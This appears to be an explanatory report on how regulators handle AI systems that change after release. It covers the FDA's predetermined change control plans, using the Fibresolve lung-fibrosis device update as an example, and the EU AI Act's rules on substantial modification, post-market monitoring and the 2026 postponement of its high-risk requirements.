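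### Fibresolve: a plan carried out

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring disease of the lungs that is hard to distinguish from more than 200 others. The FDA authorised it, together with a plan for updating it, through the De Novo route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, some of whom work for IMVARIA, describe the first update under that plan in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026).

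Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Version 2 then combines the two models' outputs. If the breathing measurement is missing, the device uses version 1.

The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients from two US centres whose results had supported the original authorisation. Of these patients, 83 had IPF. Version 2 had to meet the original requirements of sensitivity above 30 percent and specificity above 80 percent. The protocol also required evidence that neither measure had fallen by 10 percentage points or more.

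| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed. It recognised 37 of the 83 IPF cases, up from 34, and correctly ruled out IPF in 191 of the other 217 patients, up from 188. The two versions disagreed about only ten patients, and version 2 was right about eight of them. If each version were equally likely to be right when they disagreed, version 2 would do at least that well about 5.5 percent of the time, so the evidence of improvement is weak. The evidence that version 2 is not much worse is considerably stronger. The extra information did not help among patients whose lung function was still good, where both versions found only 11.8 percent of IPF cases.

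The 10-point margin was wide for a device that recognised 41 percent of cases, because a drop that large would make it miss about a quarter of the patients it had previously found. The results were much better than the margin required.

Testing both versions on the same patients avoids differences between groups, which makes a small study more informative. But the cases came from registries and trials that enrolled patients between 2005 and 2018. The test could show that version 2 performed at least as well as version 1 on those patients, but not that either version still worked as well on the scanners and patients of 2026. The new model was also trained on the same group of patients as version 1, so the update added a new design and new inputs but used no data from the device's use in hospitals.

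### Changes that nobody planned

A manufacturer can list only the changes it foresees when it applies, but drift is often unexpected. Suppose a new disease appears that looks like pneumonia on a chest X-ray, and the manufacturer of a pneumonia detector wants the device to tell the two apart. The manufacturer needs newly labelled cases, a new kind of output and probably a new statement of what the device is for. Its earlier plan is unlikely to have listed all this, so it has to make a new submission when doctors most need the update.

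The FDA can review changes in advance because a plan must list them specifically. Before it authorises a plan, it must be satisfied that the device would remain safe and effective with each listed change. For example, it can assess a proposal to retrain a model on the same type of data and release the new version only if it passes a stated test. If a company instead proposed to make whatever improvements it later thought useful, the FDA would have no specific change or test to assess. The FDA also keeps most changes to a device's indications for use out of plans, because it says it would have difficulty assessing their effect on safety and effectiveness in advance.

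The restriction also leaves the manufacturer some freedom, because the plan has to describe the change but not predict what will make it necessary. A plan can make drift a trigger for retraining without predicting what will cause the drift. It can also cover equipment that does not exist yet. In one of the FDA's examples, which Brown and Szewczyk summarise, the manufacturer of software for examining skin lesions may extend it to additional smartphones if their cameras meet minimum specifications. Adding thermal images or offering the software directly to patients falls outside the plan. The FDA will also accept a broader set of changes if the manufacturer commits to more comprehensive tests, so a company that wants more freedom later has to write a more thorough test protocol before it applies.

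## When does a learning system need a new assessment under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, reserves its strictest requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. Others are used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. A provider (normally the company that developed the system) must complete a conformity assessment before putting a high-risk system on the market. This assessment shows that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

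A system that keeps learning will eventually differ from the version that passed its assessment. Like the FDA's rules, the Act lets the provider specify some changes in advance, but it leaves more of the checking to the provider than they do.

### The rule and its exception

The Act's current wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's edition that marks the changes of July 2026. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the current user simply keeps the modified system and nobody sells it again. Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if:

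1. it happens after the system has gone on the market or into service;
2. the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment; and
3. it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the intended purpose that the assessment covered.

All three conditions must hold. An unplanned menu redesign would normally fail the third, and a planned change to the model fails the second.

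The word "affects" is broad, and the European Commission's *Recital 128* makes it broader. The recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, refers to any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. On that reading, a provider could need a new assessment even for a version that would pass it.

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Point 2(f) of Annex IV requires a detailed description of these changes and of the technical means that will keep the system compliant. Point 2(g) requires signed and dated test reports, including reports on the predetermined changes. Recital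 128 adds that the changes must have been assessed in the initial assessment as well as documented.

The exception covers performance as well as the method of learning. A provider that documents monthly retraining but not how far accuracy may change as a result has described only part of the change. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by Daniel Schnurr for the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), likewise concludes that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

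Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Online learning fits this description, and an agent that changes through its stored notes apparently does too, since the recital doesn't mention model weights. Retraining that engineers start by hand fits less well, but it can still avoid a new assessment under the second condition if the provider planned it from the beginning.

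### Duties that continue after release

A provider does not need a new assessment for a predetermined change, but the system must still meet the Act's requirements. In a system that keeps learning, biased outputs can shape later inputs. Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate these feedback loops, or reduce them as far as possible. For example, if a hiring tool ranks older applicants too low, few of them get jobs. The next round of training data then contains little evidence that older applicants do well, and the retrained tool may rank them lower still.

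Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects and analyses data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to judge whether the system still complies. Article 12 requires the system to keep logs that help identify situations that could lead to a substantial modification. If the provider finds that the system no longer complies, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, even if a change the provider had planned caused the problem.

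Under Article 25, a customer or other third party that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties, as long as the system remains high-risk. A hospital that retrains a diagnostic tool in a way its supplier never planned could therefore be responsible for a new conformity assessment. The original provider is no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new one. The July 2026 amendments specify that this help includes documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing, where relevant. However, according to CERRE, the Act does not appear to require the customer to tell the original provider about the modification.

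### Who checks the planned changes

For every Annex III purpose except biometrics, providers assess their own systems by a procedure called internal control. The provider verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. The provider of a hiring tool therefore both draws up the list of permitted changes and decides whether it is good enough.

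Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may use internal control only if they have fully applied the relevant official standards or specifications. Otherwise they need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by an EU state. The notified body examines the documentation and can demand further tests or run its own. The provider must then inform it of any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, and the notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. The Act does not expressly exempt predetermined changes from this duty, so a cautious provider might report those too.

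A notified body's certificate also expires, after at most four years for Annex III systems and five for products under EU safety law. The provider can extend it only after a reassessment. Systems under internal control have no equivalent scheduled reassessment.

| System | Who reviews planned changes before release? | Who checks each planned update? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool, EU | Provider | Provider |
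| Face recognition without full use of standards, EU | Notified body | Provider, with periodic audits by the notified body |
| High-risk AI medical device, EU | Notified body | Provider, with periodic audits and any further check that device law requires |
| AI medical device with a PCCP, US | FDA | Manufacturer |

The FDA can therefore refuse a vague plan before the device goes on sale. In the EU, an authority may not see a hiring tool's planned changes until something has gone wrong. National market surveillance authorities can then obtain the documentation, the training and test data and, if those are not enough, the source code. A provider that skips a required assessment risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although smaller companies face lower limits.

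The Act may offer the public more information than the American system does. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to list the predetermined changes. Providers of most Annex III systems must also enter those instructions in a public EU database, with exceptions for policing and border control. A job applicant could in principle look up how a vendor plans to change its hiring tool, whereas the public information about FDA plans is often incomplete.

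### Changes to a hiring tool

CERRE applies the definition to a tool that a retailer bought to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. In the clearest case, the HR department also starts using it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes give the tool a new purpose, as well as data and functions that the original assessment did not cover. They are likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

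Routine retraining is harder to classify. Suppose the HR department periodically retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are the same kind as before, but performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. Whether the retailer needs a new assessment then depends largely on what the vendor wrote before release.

The Act sets no figures, but the vendor's documentation might allow retraining as long as the tool agrees with expert recruiters on at least 85 percent of all applicants and at least 82 percent of those in each age group. A new version that scores 88 percent overall and 84 percent for applicants over fifty would stay within that plan. A version that scores 89 percent overall but only 80 percent for applicants over fifty would fall outside it, despite the better average. The drop for older applicants probably affects compliance because it bears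 on accuracy and bias, so a retailer that uses this version has probably made a substantial modification. If the documentation never mentioned retraining, even the first version could count as a substantial modification.

In another variant, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one, and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. CERRE leaves open whether this requires a new assessment, because that depends on what the initial assessment anticipated. The exception for learning systems seems a poor fit, since the tool did not adapt by itself. A better argument against requiring a new assessment would be that the vendor planned the replacement. The vendor could not have known how a future model would perform, but it could have specified the tests that any replacement had to pass.

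A change need not involve the model. The HR department might adjust the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off through an interface supplied by the vendor. The code and training data would stay the same, but different people would get interviews. The vendor presumably foresaw some adjustments when it supplied the interface, though perhaps not every combination. The retailer might also start using the unmodified tool for all its vacancies, from shop assistant to manager. That would widen the tool's purpose within a single Annex III category, and the Act doesn't specify how much widening amounts to a modification.

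### A permitted update that disturbs other systems

In CERRE's hospital example, four systems from different vendors pass information to one another. System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before surgery. System B uses that estimate when it suggests doses of anaesthetic. System C monitors patients on the ward and sets looser alarm thresholds for those System A rates as low-risk, so that nurses hear fewer false alarms. System D uses System C's output to help allocate beds.

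The provider of System A recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The provider had declared this change in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the vendors of Systems B and C had validated their products with the old ratings. Suppose System C sounds an alarm at a pulse of 110 for high-risk patients and 130 for low-risk patients, and the update moves an 80-year-old woman from high-risk to low-risk. The new rating may be a better estimate of her risk from surgery, but her pulse now has to rise by another 20 beats a minute before a nurse hears the alarm. System D may then receive misleading information about how many patients need intensive care.

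For System C's provider, this is drift. A substantial modification requires a change to a system, and nobody has changed System C. The change to System A was permitted. The hospital can therefore end up with a less safe combination even though no single product needs a new assessment.

Article 72 partly addresses this by requiring monitoring to include interactions with other AI systems where relevant. But monitoring may reveal the problem only after patients have been exposed to it, and System C's provider may not know that System A has changed. The Act has few rules on how companies in such a chain should notify one another. System A's provider could commit in its plan to notifying the providers of connected systems in advance, but Article 43(4) does not require this.

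### Systems without an assessed baseline

Applying the definition means comparing a changed system with the one in the initial conformity assessment. A general-purpose chatbot or assistant often has no such assessment, because its provider did not put it on the market for a high-risk purpose. Without one, there is no assessed purpose or list of predetermined changes to compare the system with, however much it learns.

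Article 25 applies a different test to these systems, based on their purpose. A company that builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose system and uses it to filter and rank CVs becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if the underlying model stays the same. It must then carry out a conformity assessment, which provides a baseline for judging later changes.

The boundary is less clear when a company gives all its employees a general assistant and some HR staff use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. CERRE warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems. With a high threshold, the assistant could come to influence hiring without anyone having assessed it for that purpose. Agents make the boundary even harder to draw, because an agent with access to a company's files and software might take on part of a high-risk task while pursuing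 a broader goal, even though nobody had decided to use it for that task.

### How detailed must the plan be?

Annex IV requires a "detailed description" of predetermined changes, but the Act does not specify how much detail is enough. CERRE points out that providers can choose the scope of the initial assessment strategically. A broad scope lets a provider and its customers make many changes without a new assessment, while a narrow scope makes customers who adapt the product more likely to become providers themselves.

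Under internal control, a provider could reserve the right to make any later improvement. Recital 128 counts against such an open-ended clause because it requires the changes to be assessed. But a recital only helps to interpret the law, and because no outside reviewer checks the system before release, an authority would have to object afterwards.

CERRE proposes that the Commission's guidance should contain three things:

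- **Criteria for when a change affects compliance.** These would cover new functions that bring new risks, and significant shifts in performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. Numerical thresholds could support them where feasible.
- **A classification of changes by where they occur.** A provider can change the model, the surrounding system (its tools, data sources or instructions), the safeguards, or the arrangements for human oversight.
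- **Lists of examples.** These would show changes that do and do not count as substantial. EU guidance on medical device software already gives examples of this kind, with a decision flowchart.

The paper also recommends that routine updates should normally stay outside the regime, so that providers don't avoid improving their products for fear of a new assessment. This would suit Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which were among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, though the paper states that its views are the author's own. But it also suggests a periodic review of whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification, which would add to companies' work. The review would guard against bio-creep if it compared the current system with the one originally assessed.

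A new assessment doesn't have to repeat every test. The Act's concept of substantial modification draws on the EU's general guide to product rules, which says that manufacturers don't have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. But it may be hard to show that retraining a neural network has left any aspect of its behaviour unaffected.

### The position in December 2026

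The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and the national bodies for conformity assessment were late. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) records. The final text confirms the dates in earlier drafts:

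| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III purposes, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amending regulation replaced Article 43(3) but did not change Article 43(4), so the rule on substantial modification and the exception for learning systems still stand. It also replaced a planned binding template for post-market monitoring with guidance, which the Commission must adopt by 2 September 2027.

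Under Article 111, a high-risk system that goes on the market before the relevant new date generally comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A hiring tool that a private company starts using in November 2027 could therefore keep learning for years without a conformity assessment. Anyone who later has to judge whether its design has changed significantly will have no original list of predetermined changes to consult.

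Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that the draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026 deal only with which systems are high-risk. In June, CERRE still described the guidelines on substantial modification as forthcoming, and none seem to have appeared since.

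Medical devices also have to satisfy the EU's device regulations, which have their own rules on significant changes. In December 2025 the Commission proposed amending those regulations to allow predetermined change control plans. The July 2026 regulation amended only the AI Act and the EU's rules on aviation and machinery, so it did not introduce such plans. The device proposal needs separate approval from the European Parliament and the Council. Without that approval, a manufacturer could plan an update in a way that satisfies Article 43(4) of the AI Act and still need a notified body's approval under device law before releasing it.
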